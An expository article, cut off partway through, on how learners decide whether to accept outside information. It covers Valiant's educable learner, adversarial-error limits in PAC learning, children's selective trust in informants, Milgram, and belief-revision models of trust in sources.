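# Source-based and content-based policies for accepting outside information

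## What it means for a learner to accept outside information

A learner with a source-based policy accepts or rejects information according to who or what it comes from, as when someone takes a pill because a doctor recommended it. A learner with a content-based policy judges the claim itself, usually by comparing it with what they already believe, as when someone throws away a letter about a lottery win because they never bought a ticket. Most people use both policies, often within the same conversation.

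Philosophers have argued for centuries about when to accept outside information, under the name of testimony. Psychologists, computer scientists and biologists who study how animals copy one another have each approached the question from their own field. It matters most for a *standalone learner*, meaning a person, animal or machine that changes its behaviour based on outside information without a supervisor choosing that information for it. A child in a classroom is only partly a standalone learner, since somebody has vetted the textbook, but the same child using a phone on the bus home is fully one.

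The question in this form comes from Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, who arrived at it by asking what makes humans different from other animals.

### A gap in the model of an educable learner

In *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024), Valiant argues that humans are unusually *educable*, meaning that they can learn in three ways and combine them. First, an educable system learns from examples. After seeing enough pictures labelled "elephant" or "not an elephant", it can label a new one. Second, it chains together things it learned on separate occasions, as people do when they plan an evening out step by step in their heads. Third, it takes instruction, in the sense of teaching rather than commands. When somebody states a theory of physics or politics, the learner can apply it immediately without having experienced any of the evidence.

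Nothing in that list helps the learner find out whether the theory is true. Valiant made this point when the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed him about the book, and added that he had not fully appreciated it until he had worked out the model. A student of quantum mechanics can follow the lectures, solve the problems and pass the exam without ever testing the theory. She cannot repeat the experiments behind it, so she has to trust the teacher. A student of a crank theory with a fluent lecturer and a consistent set of exercises would have much the same experience.

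A learner can be misled even before any teaching, because examples can be faked too. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one of the simplest algorithms in Valiant's theory of learning from examples. The algorithm starts with every condition that might belong to the rule and deletes each one that a positive example violates. Suppose the rule is that a bird has wings and feathers. Real birds eliminate conditions such as "is black" and "can swim", leaving "has wings" and "has feathers". If someone adds a single bat labelled "bird", the algorithm deletes "has feathers", and no number of honest examples will restore it, because the algorithm only ever deletes conditions.

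Valiant considered false examples in 1985, a year after he published his theory of learning, and suspected that learning might be feasible only when they are rare. Kearns and Li proved him roughly right in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their model, each example has a fixed probability η of coming from an adversary who knows the true rule and the learning algorithm's internal state, and who can supply any example. To keep its error rate below ε, the learner needs η to be below ε/(1 + ε), under very weak conditions on the kind of rule. More examples or computing time do not change this limit. For 90 percent accuracy, fewer than about 10 percent of the examples can be bad.

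The proof can be illustrated with berries. A learner wants to tell safe berries from poisonous ones and misclassify fewer than a tenth of each kind. It can ask for an example of either kind, but one time in eleven an enemy answers.

- In one possible world, nine tenths of the safe berries are black and a tenth are red. White berries are poisonous, and the enemy passes them off as safe. The "safe" basket fills up nine parts black, one part red, one part white.
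- In another possible world, nine tenths of the safe berries are black and a tenth are white. Red berries are poisonous, and the enemy passes them off as safe. The "safe" basket fills up exactly as before.

The enemy can arrange the "poisonous" basket in the same way, so the learner sees identical evidence in both worlds. Whatever fixed rule it adopts for red and white berries, in one of those worlds it misclassifies at least a tenth of the safe berries or at least a tenth of the poisonous ones. Examining the berries more closely doesn't help. Knowing which berries came from the enemy, which is information about the source, would help. Eating one would also help, but it might be poisonous.

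(The limit appears in the literature in two versions, a factor of about two apart. A learner that tosses a coin over every red and white berry is wrong about only half of them in either world. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) puts the best achievable error at about η/(1 − η) for a learner that must commit to a fixed rule, and proves that no learner of any kind can get below half that figure. Set the halved figure equal to ε, solve for η, and the ceiling becomes 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is the version in the 2025 survey. For 10 percent error that is one bad example in six instead of one in eleven.)

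A learner can tolerate far more random errors than deliberate ones. If a careless teacher mislabels genuine examples at random, a learner with enough examples can still learn some quite rich kinds of rule at error rates approaching one half, because the errors average out. An adversary chooses errors that won't average out. Kearns and Li's result is a worst case, and few real liars know their victim's state of mind as well as this adversary does. Still, the gap between one half and their limit of one in eleven is a fair measure of how much it matters whether errors are deliberate.

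In *Why Education Should Be Humanity's Central Focus*, a short summary of the book, Valiant writes that people are badly equipped for that difference. Our ancestors learned about food, warmth and shelter from a world that was not trying to deceive them, so trusting their senses served them well. That seems right about what they could see for themselves, but less obviously right about what their neighbours told them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, point out that people's interests rarely coincide exactly, and argue that human communication could not have remained useful to listeners unless defences against deceit had evolved along with it. They offer this as a claim for others to investigate and do not try to prove it in detail. The two positions can both be true if the defences exist but are weak. Valiant comes close to conceding this, since he told Carroll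 that people are born with some strategies for deciding whom to believe, but not very powerful ones.

Valiant distinguishes *belief choice* from *belief verification*. In belief choice, the learner decides whether to accept a message by looking at its source or comparing it with beliefs the learner already holds. In belief verification, the learner tests the message against the world, using stored examples, new observations or experiments. A student who dismisses a perpetual-motion machine because it conflicts with the conservation of energy is making a belief choice, but she would be verifying if she checked the inventor's claim against the readings in last term's lab notebook. Verification is often better, but nobody can do much of it. Valiant's example is a news report from half a world away, which hardly any reader can investigate. Learners therefore rely mostly on belief choice, and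 Valiant doubts that any one way of doing it is best in every environment.

### Understanding, believing, obeying

A learner accepts a message when it lets the message change, fully or partly, what it believes or does. A learner can understand a message without accepting it. Valiant remarked to Carroll that people can follow a film and draw out its implications without caring whether any of it happened. The same ability lets them follow a theory they don't intend to adopt.

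Sperber and colleagues build their account on the difference between understanding a claim and accepting it. A speaker, they argue, wants her audience to recognise what she means, and also to believe it or act on it. She can succeed at one and fail at the other. In one of their examples, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies that Joan has money. Andy had thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic. He takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because only that would be worth telling him. If he interpreted people so as to agree with them, he would take her to mean that Joan has *some* money, which he already believed. He understands Barbara's claim whether or not he goes on to believe it.

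Some experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues in the early 1990s seem to be evidence against this. They told participants that they would be learning Hopi words, and showed them statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal marking it true or false. Sometimes they distracted the participants during the signal. Participants later tended to remember the false statements from those trials as true. Gilbert took this to mean that the mind first accepts whatever it understands, and that any rejection happens in a second step, which distraction can prevent.

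Sperber and colleagues answer that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is *not* a star, so the participants had no reason to remember it and guessed "true" when pressed. They cite a later experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov that was much like Gilbert's but used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. Gilbert's finding therefore seems to be about how people treat claims they have no stake in, and does not show that understanding a claim means believing it. In other animals, understanding and accepting a claim may not be separate at all. A monkey that ignores calls from another that often gives false alarms may disbelieve them, or may have stopped treating them as signals.

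Accepting a claim is also different from obeying an instruction. Sperber and colleagues note that a speaker who asserts something typically claims epistemic authority, meaning that they know it, while a speaker who requests something claims practical or moral authority, meaning that others should comply with them. People often have one kind of authority without the other. A physicist should turn left when a traffic officer tells her to, but she need not take the officer's word on quantum mechanics. Someone can also comply without agreeing, as when a soldier carries out an order he thinks is stupid. An instruction is neither true nor false, so a learner has to judge it by whether the speaker is entitled to give it and what would happen if the learner complied.

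Instructions and claims overlap. Nobody would follow the instruction "Take two of these a day" without believing a claim about the pills, and the claim "There's a car coming" is meant to make someone get out of the way.

### Degrees of acceptance

Belief is rarely all or nothing, and it is usually measured as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A claim's *prior plausibility* is the probability a learner gives it before hearing anyone assert it. A source's *reliability* is the probability that it reports the truth on a given matter. Reliability requires both competence and honesty. An honest but ignorant source can be as unreliable as a knowledgeable liar, although the berry example shows that they are not equally dangerous.

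Odds express a probability in a form that is easier to calculate with. If a claim has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1, 0.5 gives even odds, and 0.2 gives 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, so odds of 4 to 1 become 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8. Differences near 0 and 1 are also easier to see in odds. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009, but it makes the odds about ten times as high, from 99 to 1 up to 999 to 1.

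P(A | B) means the probability of A given B, which is different from P(B | A). For example, nearly all swans are white, but most white birds are not swans. People can easily confuse the two when judging sources. If a man is innocent, his mother will almost certainly tell the court that he is, so P(she asserts it | it is true) is close to 1. But she would say the same if he were guilty, so P(it is true | she asserts it) is hardly higher than P(it is true).

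A learner may have reason to act on a claim without believing it, because the right action also depends on the stakes. Someone who gives "the ice is too thin" a probability of 0.1 does not believe it, but should still stay off the ice.

### A test for telling the policies apart

A policy is a rule that determines the degree a to which a learner accepts information, given its source s, its content c and the learner's present beliefs B. We can write this as a = π(s, c, B). B includes all the learner's beliefs, including those about sources, such as "Joan knows about prints".

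The two pure forms now have a simple test, which is to swap one ingredient and hold the others still. Keep the source and change the content: under a pure source policy the verdict stays the same. Keep the content and change the source: under a pure content policy the verdict stays the same. With invented figures, for a doctor and a stranger who each make an ordinary claim about aspirin and a wild one:

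| Policy | Doctor: "it thins the blood" | Doctor: "it cures baldness" | Stranger: "it thins the blood" | Stranger: "it cures baldness" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pure content | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Mixed | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

A policy can pass both halves of the test only if neither swap ever makes a difference, which means it gives every message from everyone the same degree of acceptance. Total gullibility and total scepticism are two such policies.

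The strict test needs a repair because it rules out some clear judgements about sources. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is usually reliable about Japanese prints, but less so when she wants to sell the print in question. The first part is clearly a judgement about a source, yet it fails the test because the verdict changes if Joan talks about plumbing instead. Swapping claims only within a topic fixes this, and it matches the definition of reliability as holding *on a given matter*. But it doesn't fix the case where Joan is selling. There, "this print is an original" deserves less trust than "this print is a copy", even though the speaker and the print are the same, because the first claim would make her money. This difference depends on how the claim bears on the speaker's interests, which is a fact about neither the source nor the content alone.

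Sperber and colleagues list logical proofs among the things one can believe from an untrustworthy source. If a listener can check every step of a proof, it doesn't matter whether the person presenting it is a known liar. But nearly all readers of a two-hundred-page proof will check a few steps and rely on the author's reputation for the rest. So the same text can call for a content policy from an expert and a source policy from everyone else.

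The same authors list "I am mute", said aloud, among the things not to believe even from a trustworthy speaker. The words are false whoever says them, so rejecting them seems to depend only on content, but the claim changes with the speaker because "I" refers to a different person each time. If the claim is fixed as "Anna is mute", it is false when Anna says it aloud, but it may be true when Ben says it or when Anna writes it down. Whether to accept it depends on the combination of claim, speaker and manner of delivery, which neither a purely source-based nor a purely content-based policy can capture.

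A listener can apply one policy to an argument's premises and another to the inference drawn from them. The philosopher Paul Grice, whom Sperber and colleagues quote, observed that when someone argues for a conclusion, "the premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work", where U is the speaker. This is true of the step from premises to conclusion, which the listener can judge for himself, but he may still have to trust the speaker for the premises. Suppose Andy tells Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, and she replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. If Andy had noticed the visits himself, Barbara has only drawn his attention to a connection, which anyone else could have done as well. If he hadn't, he is applying a source policy to the premise, by taking her word for the visits, and a content policy to the inference, by working out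 for himself that Steve may have a girlfriend.

A policy for judging messages can still be a source policy when the messages carry no names. Suppose a reader recognises a colleague's phrasing in an anonymous note and believes the note because that colleague is usually right. He is following a source policy, although he has looked only at the text. His confidence would drop if the same claim were rewritten without the colleague's phrasing, but it would stay the same if the claim changed and the phrasing did not. Whether a policy is source-based or content-based depends on how the learner uses a feature of the message, regardless of whether that feature appears in the signature or the body.

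Repetition is hard to classify as a matter of source or content. A claim's content is the same whether one person makes it or forty do, so a learner who is more convinced by forty is responding to a fact about sources. It should then matter to him whether the forty found out separately or all heard it from the same person. But people forget who told them things. After a month, the claim may just feel familiar to the learner, and it is now in B among his other beliefs. The next message that agrees with it will seem plausible to him on its content alone.

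## Policies based on the source

Someone following a source policy has to tell good sources from bad ones without judging what the sources are saying now, so they rely on cues about the source itself. Suppose a visitor is lost and wants to find the station. She can go by familiarity and ask the friend she is travelling with, by group membership and ask a passer-by who shares her accent, or by authority and ask a police officer. She can go by confidence, asking several people and believing the one who sounds most certain. She can go by access to the facts and ask a man wheeling a suitcase, who may have just come from the station. Or she can go by track record and return to the shopkeeper whose directions worked yesterday.

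Some of these cues are much better evidence of the truth than others. The man with the suitcase has probably just seen the station, and the officer probably knows the town. Confidence is useful evidence when people are candid about their doubts, but a liar can fake it and an honest person can be confidently wrong. A shared accent is, if anything, a reason for less trust here, because it suggests that the speaker is also a visitor.

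People start using such cues very young. *Children's Selective Learning from Others* (Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill, 2010) describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds saw a remote-controlled black spider while in a room with either their mother or a stranger. The infants were more likely to follow their mother's fear or happiness than the stranger's. In another experiment, 16-month-olds looked longer than usual when a speaker correctly named an object she couldn't see, as if they wondered how she knew. Among adults' habits, *The Parameters of Educability* (Valiant, 2024) lists following opinion leaders and agreeing with the groups they belong to.

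### Competence and benevolence

Reliability requires honesty as well as competence, and Sperber and colleagues call this honesty *benevolence*. A benevolent source in this sense must care whether what they say is true, but does not have to be pleasant. A rude doctor is benevolent if she means to give her patient accurate information.

Neither knowledge nor honesty makes up for a lack of the other. If a source knows the answer nine times in ten and, independently, passes on what it knows nine times in ten, the listener gets a known truth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the time. If the source always knows the answer but is honest only one time in five, the listener gets it 0.2 of the time. Most cues are evidence about only one of the two. The man's suitcase is evidence that he has probably seen the station, but not that he would be honest with a tourist. The visitor's friend surely means well, but may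 be as lost as she is.

Both virtues also vary with the topic, the audience and the occasion, so the most accurate policy would rate each source separately for each combination. Somebody who knows fifty people and cares about twenty topics would need a thousand ratings, even before allowing for differences between occasions, such as when one of the fifty is trying to sell something. Forming a single overall impression of each person would require only fifty. According to Sperber and colleagues, people do sometimes make the more precise judgments, but they commonly settle for the general impression.

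People also judge trustworthiness quickly. Sperber and colleagues report an experiment in which Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked, and asked them to rate each person. The hurried and unhurried ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.69 for attractiveness and 0.52 for competence. A longer look therefore did little to change people's judgments of trustworthiness, though the correlation doesn't measure whether those judgments were accurate.

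A general impression of somebody can be justified if it comes from how they have behaved. Sperber and colleagues point out that people who deal with the same neighbours for years may benefit more from a reputation for honesty than from an occasional lie. Some will therefore adopt honesty as a general policy, and a neighbour who has noticed this can trust them on many topics. Watching a speaker's face for signs of lying works much less well. In the research that Sperber and colleagues review, even trained people are bad at it, including when the liars are three years old. Considering what the speaker stands to gain usually works better.

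Children judge sources both by general impression and by topic. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that young children expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice, which is a crude general impression. But when children aged three and older meet one person who is good at naming toys and another who is good at mending them, they ask the first what a toy is called and take a broken toy to the second. Matching trust to the topic takes little effort when there are only two people and two jobs.

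### Children choosing between informants

In the standard experiment, two informants give a child different names for an object the child has never seen. Nothing about the object favours either name, so the child can only go by the informants. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) first let three- and four-year-olds hear one informant name objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. The children who could consistently say which informant was unreliable, or which was reliable, then preferred the reliable informant's names for new objects. The others chose indiscriminately.

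The child didn't know those informants. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, asked what happens when a child's own teacher gets things wrong. They tested 61 children: 20 three-year-olds, 21 four-year-olds and 20 five-year-olds. Each child watched films of two teachers, one from the child's own school or class and one the child didn't know. The teacher who was familiar to half the children was unfamiliar to the other half, so a preference for the familiar teacher could not come from one woman's pleasant manner.

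The experiment had three stages. First, the teachers gave conflicting names and uses for unfamiliar bits of hardware. For example, one called a rubber squeegee a "snegg" and the other a "hoon". The experimenter asked the child whom to consult, and then whose answer was right. Next, the teachers named four everyday objects. One got all four right and the other got all four wrong, such as by calling a brush a plate. Finally, the teachers disagreed about four more unfamiliar objects. The table gives the percentage of trials on which children endorsed the familiar teacher's answer, where guessing would give 50.

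| Age | Before, if she was about to be right | After she was right | Before, if she was about to be wrong | After she was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 64 | 61 | 66 | 57 |
| 4 | 63 | 93 | 68 | 52 |
| 5 | 71 | 88 | 79 | 15 |

All three ages started out preferring their own teacher. The three-year-olds' preference hardly changed, whether she was right or wrong. The four-year-olds trusted her more if she had been right and seemed to lose their preference if she had been wrong, although that fall was too small to be statistically significant. If their teacher had been wrong, the five-year-olds switched to the stranger. Each figure comes from only ten or eleven children, so the exact percentages could easily have been different. The five-year-olds also came from a kindergarten in another town and had begun some formal lessons, so age was not the only difference between the groups.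 But a fall from 79 to 15 percent is hard to explain by either problem.

The three-year-olds had noticed their own teacher's mistakes. Every child in the experiment correctly named each everyday object when asked what it was. Corriveau and Harris also asked the children which teacher had been good at answering. Straight after their own teacher's errors, the three-year-olds got 67 percent of these questions right. Four trials later they got 27 percent right, because many now said that she had done well. The five-year-olds scored 93 and 90 percent at the same two points. The youngest children seem to have remembered the episode in a way that fitted what they already thought of their teacher.

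Corriveau and Harris think children most likely trust a familiar teacher because they have had many friendly dealings with that person. They cite an experiment by Mascaro in which three-, four- and five-year-olds met a puppet that caressed the experimenter and another that hit him. When the puppets disagreed about a hidden object, all three ages tended to believe the nice one, so the children may have been using benevolence as a substitute for competence. Corriveau and Harris doubt that the trust comes only from the teacher's months of naming things correctly, a record too long for four errors to undo. Older children have heard many more correct statements, yet they showed no stronger initial preference for the familiar teacher. Mere exposure doesn't explain the preference well either. In an earlier study by the same researchers and a colleague, children who had an avoidant relationship with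 their mother in infancy did not prefer her word to a stranger's at age four or five, although they had seen her constantly.

The wider literature supports this change with age. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, pooled 51 studies containing 88 experiments on children aged three to six. Children favoured both knowledgeable informants and those with attractive social characteristics, with medium to large effects for each. When the less knowledgeable informant was more socially appealing, four- to six-year-olds consistently preferred the more knowledgeable one, but three-year-olds showed no such reliable preference.

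Accent follows the same pattern. Valiant, drawing on a book by Harris, reports that when two strangers have similar records of accuracy, a child more readily believes the one who is closer in culture, for example in accent. In *Accuracy trumps accent in children's endorsement of object labels*, Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) tested the two cues against each other, using speakers with native and foreign accents. The first experiment included 61 children aged three to five. Accuracy outweighed accent when children chose which object labels to endorse, and Corriveau and colleagues conclude that children rely more on past reliability as they get older during the preschool years.

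Three-year-olds seem able to keep a record of who was right, but they set it aside when the person who was wrong is someone they know and like. Koenig and Harris (2005) tested 119 preschoolers in three experiments and found that four-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, favoured a previously accurate stranger. But Corriveau and Harris describe a later version by Pasquini and colleagues that was easier to follow, because the informants kept the same seats, the experimenter repeated what each had said, and the child saw four demonstrations instead of three. In that version, three-year-olds preferred the accurate informant too. In *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure* (2009), Corriveau and Harris found that the preference can last for days. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn from Others*, reviewed 63 papers covering 6,525 participants and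 found selective word learning even in the youngest samples.

The two-informant design makes the child choose somebody, and a child who prefers the better informant might still believe either one if that informant were the only one present. Ronfard and Lane (2016) point out that a child outside the laboratory usually hears one person at a time, often someone the child has dealt with many times, and that three- and four-year-olds tend to go on following a single informant who has been wrong. *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* reports this as the main finding of three experiments with 182 children of the same ages. The preference for accuracy is therefore better evidence of how children rank sources than of how much they trust the lowest-ranked one.

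The youngest children seem especially inclined to trust speech. In one experiment in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an adult misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was, either by telling them the wrong place or by marking it with an arrow. All the children were fooled at first, but those who saw the arrow quickly learned to look in the other place, while those who were told the wrong place kept being fooled. A source that is always wrong about which of two places holds a sticker is as useful as one that is always right, once the listener notices the pattern, as the children did with the arrow.

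### Mistakes with an excuse

A track record shows how often a source has been right or wrong, but not why. A speaker who named four objects wrongly while wearing a blindfold may be reliable once she takes it off. Nurmsoo and Robinson tested this case with three- and four-year-olds. The children could say that the blindfold had caused the errors, but they still avoided the speaker's names for new objects after she had removed it. They trusted her no more than they trusted a speaker who had made the same errors with her eyes open.

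On a lean reading, children predict a speaker's future accuracy directly from her past accuracy. Nurmsoo and colleagues compare this with the way people treat a clock that has been losing time, since they don't ask why it is slow before deciding not to rely on it. On a richer reading, children use past accuracy as a clue to whether the speaker is the kind of person who gets things right, so a good excuse for past errors ought to count.

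The blindfold result supports the lean reading, but results from another game support the rich one. An experimenter hides one of two toys, such as a brown or a white teddy bear, in a tunnel. One player may look at it through a window, and the other may only feel it, which gives no clue to its colour. Three- and four-year-olds more often believed a speaker who had looked at the toy than one who had only felt it. They also forgave past errors by a speaker who had only been allowed to feel the toy, but were much less forgiving of one who had looked and still got the colour wrong.

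Nurmsoo and colleagues suggest that children may be stricter about words because a wrong word does lasting damage, whereas the colour of a hidden bear stops mattering when the game ends. Or it may be harder to keep track of two speakers than one. Either way, the naming task shows that relying on a speaker's track record can mean rejecting good information. By about four, children can also discount an informant's correct answers if the informant needed help to give them. *When Being Right Is Not Enough* found that four- and five-year-olds preferred to ask an informant who had been right unaided rather than one who had always needed someone else's help, while three-year-olds did not.

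### Monkeys that ignore false alarms

Keeping a track record doesn't require language. Sperber and colleagues cite work on vervet monkeys (Cheney and Seyfarth) and rhesus monkeys (Gouzoules and colleagues) showing that monkeys do not act on an alarm call from an individual that has given a series of false alarms.

Sperber and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that the caller's calls have become background noise to the other monkeys, as trains do to people who live near a railway. This explanation doesn't require the monkeys to disbelieve the caller.

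Under the simpler reading, the monkeys do not disbelieve the caller, but they still follow a source policy. Their policy is source-based if they would respond to the same call from another monkey, whether they ignore this caller because they have reasoned about its honesty or because they have grown used to its voice. Either way, they risk staying where they are when the discredited monkey sees a real leopard.

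### Milgram and authority

Valiant gives Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s as an example of trust in authority figures. Milgram told his subjects that they were testing learners on word associations, and instructed them to give a learner an electric shock for every mistake. The learners were working for Milgram and felt nothing, but the subjects did not know this. A majority of the subjects carried on even as the apparent shocks grew stronger and the learners pleaded for the experiment to stop.

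Milgram's experiment is certainly evidence about what people will do when someone in charge tells them to, but it is less clearly evidence about belief. In Valiant's description, the subjects believed that they were causing more and more pain. They had accepted the learner's word about the pain, which the learner was in the best position to judge, and had accepted only an instruction from Milgram.

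Some subjects may also have accepted a claim. A subject who thought "a scientist wouldn't let me do this if it were really dangerous" was relying on the experimenter's position to answer a factual question, which is what Valiant means by source-based belief choice. Another subject may have thought that the shocks were dangerous and the experiment indefensible, but lacked the nerve to walk out. A third may have suspected that the experiment was staged. All three would press the same switch, so we can't distinguish them by counting the people who pressed it. Asking them afterwards would help a little, though a person who has just hurt a stranger has a strong motive to remember having believed that it was safe. It would be better to ask the subjects, before revealing the deception, whether they would take the next shock themselves.

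The obedience result still bears on source policies, since a learner has to decide whose orders to follow as well as whose claims to believe. Most of Milgram's participants obeyed, which shows that people can be dangerously willing to follow orders, but the experiment did little to measure how much they trust an authority's claims.

### Choosing whom to ask

Computer scientists have had to make source policies explicit because a program can't rely on a vague impression of a person. Barber and Park (2004), in *Agent belief autonomy in open multi-agent systems*, consider a software agent that gets much of its information from other agents. They propose that it should choose its sources by trustworthiness (how reliable the source is), coverage (how much of what the agent needs to know the source can supply) and cost (which depends on how promptly the information arrives).

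An invented example shows why reliability alone isn't enough. A delivery driver needs to know which of ten roads are closed.

| Source | Trustworthiness | Roads covered | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic radio | 0.95 | 3 | None |
| Other drivers | 0.80 | 9 | Ten minutes |
| Council bulletin | 0.99 | 10 | One day |

Multiplying each source's trustworthiness by the number of roads it covers gives the number of correct answers she can expect: 2.85 from the radio, 7.2 from the other drivers and 9.9 from the council. If she is planning next week's round, she should wait for the bulletin. If she leaves in a quarter of an hour, the other drivers are her best source, although they are the least reliable. If today's round uses only the three roads the radio covers, she should turn on the radio, because coverage depends on what she needs to know.

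A source-based policy lets the learner choose sources before anyone has said anything, as the children did when they picked a teacher to consult. This avoids collecting messages that the learner would discard. But the driver needs a way to get the numbers in the table. Barber and Park have agents share descriptions of the sources they know, since each agent knows only a few at first hand. The driver then has to decide whose recommendations to trust, which again raises the question of where that trust starts.

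### Believing a source on some distinctions only

Barber and Park's rule picks the source but doesn't specify how much of its message to believe. A theory of *belief revision*, the branch of logic that studies how a set of beliefs should change when new information arrives, can specify this. In the standard theory, the learner always believes the new information and follows the theory's rules for giving up old beliefs. The theory therefore has the same gap that Valiant noticed in his model of an educable learner. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) adds a step before revision. For each source, the learner has a list of the distinctions it trusts that source to draw, and it weakens every report from the source until the report uses only those distinctions.

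Suppose a car owner believes that her brakes are fine and that her warranty no longer covers them. There are four possible situations:

1. The brakes are worn and the warranty covers them.
2. The brakes are worn and the warranty does not cover them.
3. The brakes are fine and the warranty covers them.
4. The brakes are fine and the warranty does not cover them.

She trusts her mechanic to tell worn brakes from good ones, but thinks he knows nothing about her warranty. So when she judges what he says, she groups situation 1 with 2 and situation 3 with 4. She trusts him to say which group she is in, but not to distinguish between situations in the same group.

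The mechanic now says, "Your brakes are worn, and the warranty covers them." This is true only in situation 1. Since she doesn't trust him to tell situation 1 from situation 2, she weakens the report to "situation 1 or situation 2". She then moves to whichever is closer to what she believed before. Situation 2 requires her to change one belief and situation 1 requires two, so she settles on situation 2 and believes that the brakes are worn and that she will have to pay. If he had said only that the warranty covers them, the report would have been true in situations 1 and 3. Weakening it in the same way would have included all four situations, so she would have learned nothing.

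Let Π be the grouping and φ the report. The learner replaces φ with Π(φ), the union of the groups that contain at least one situation where φ is true, and then revises her beliefs in the ordinary way. *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) works out the extreme cases. If all the situations are in one group, the source's reports have no effect, and if each situation has its own group, the learner believes every report in full. Between these extremes, splitting a group means trusting the source about more things.

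The method can handle trust that depends on circumstances. Suppose the mechanic often files warranty claims for worn brakes, so the owner trusts him on the warranty if the brakes are worn, but not otherwise. Situations 1 and 2 are now in separate groups, while 3 and 4 still share one. If he says that the warranty covers the brakes, the report is true in 1 and 3, and widening it adds 4, so the widened report excludes only 2. She has learned that *if* her brakes are worn, the repair will be free, and she can still believe that they are fine.

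Groupings can also change with experience. Hunter and Tadey (2023), in *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision*, replace the sharp groups with a number for each pair of situations, called a distance, which measures how strongly the learner trusts the source to tell the two apart. In their simplest rule, a correct report adds one to the distance between every situation where the report is true and every situation where it is false, and an incorrect report subtracts one. A threshold turns the distances back into groups. If the distance between worn and good brakes is 4 and the threshold is 3, the owner trusts the mechanic about brakes. One wrong report lowers the distance to 3, which is no longer above the threshold, so she stops trusting him about brakes altogether.

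Hunter and Tadey's other method is more gradual, because it weighs trust in the source against the strength of the learner's own beliefs. The learner scores each situation by how implausible she finds it, with 0 for what she believes. After a report, she adds to each situation's score its distance from the nearest situation in which the report is true. She then believes whatever has the lowest score.

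Suppose the owner had new brakes fitted last month, so she finds it quite implausible that they are worn. The four situations start with scores of 8, 5, 3 and 0. Her trust in the mechanic about the warranty is very weak, so the distance between covered and not covered is 1. He says again that the brakes are worn and covered. The table shows her new scores for three levels of trust in him about brakes.

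| Situation | Before the report | Trust of 4 | Trust of 6 | Trust of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Worn, covered | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2. Worn, not covered | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3. Fine, covered | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 4. Fine, not covered | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

At a trust of 4, she still believes that the brakes are fine. Two more correct reports about brakes would have raised the distance to 6, and she would now be undecided between situations 2 and 4. After three more, she would believe him about the brakes but still not about the warranty. The policy is now mixed, since a less surprising claim would have needed less trust. *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Hunter and Booth, 2015) uses the same distances to settle disputes between sources, so that the most trusted report prevails.

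All of these versions describe a source's competence, meaning what it can tell apart, but not its benevolence. A mechanic who earns a commission on brake repairs can still tell worn brakes from good ones, so the grouping stays the same and the owner believes him when he lies. Booth and Hunter prove that their method is open to this general kind of manipulation, since a source can sometimes have an incentive to pass on misleading information. The owner could lower her trust in anyone who profits from the answer, but she would have to know who profits. She would also want to trust "your brakes are worn" less than "your brakes are fine", as with the print that Joan is selling. A grouping can't express that because it treats the two reports as drawing the same distinction.

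### What a source policy gains and loses

The main argument for source policies is that they work on claims the learner has no means of judging. A child who hears a squeegee called both a "snegg" and a "hoon" can't tell which name is right by looking at it. The same is true of a stranger's name, a date in ancient history or the result of an experiment that needs a particle accelerator. Without some way of choosing sources, the learner would have to accept all such claims, reject them all or pick at random. A source policy also takes little effort to apply once the learner has it, because one decision to trust a textbook covers thousands of sentences.

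The main argument against source-based policies is that no source is uniformly good or bad. Suppose two sources each make 100 claims, and one is right 90 times and the other 60 times. A learner who believes everything from the first and nothing from the second accepts 10 false claims and rejects 60 true ones. Believing both sources recovers those 60 true claims but lets in 40 more false ones, while believing neither rejects 150 true claims to avoid 50 false ones. Partial trust reduces these losses, but a learner who considers only the source must still trust its true and false claims equally.

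Better ratings reduce the damage, which is why it helps to rate a source separately on each topic and to consider whether a mistake had an excuse. But even perfect ratings leave some damage, because a source correctly rated as 90 percent reliable is still wrong 10 percent of the time. To do better, the learner needs a way to tell the source's claims apart. Even the three-year-olds who stayed loyal to their teacher could do this for everyday objects. They believed what she said about unfamiliar hardware but still called a brush a brush.

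## Policies based on the content

The children who kept calling a brush a brush compared what they heard with what they already knew. A learner with a content-based policy makes this comparison for every message and can do so in several ways.

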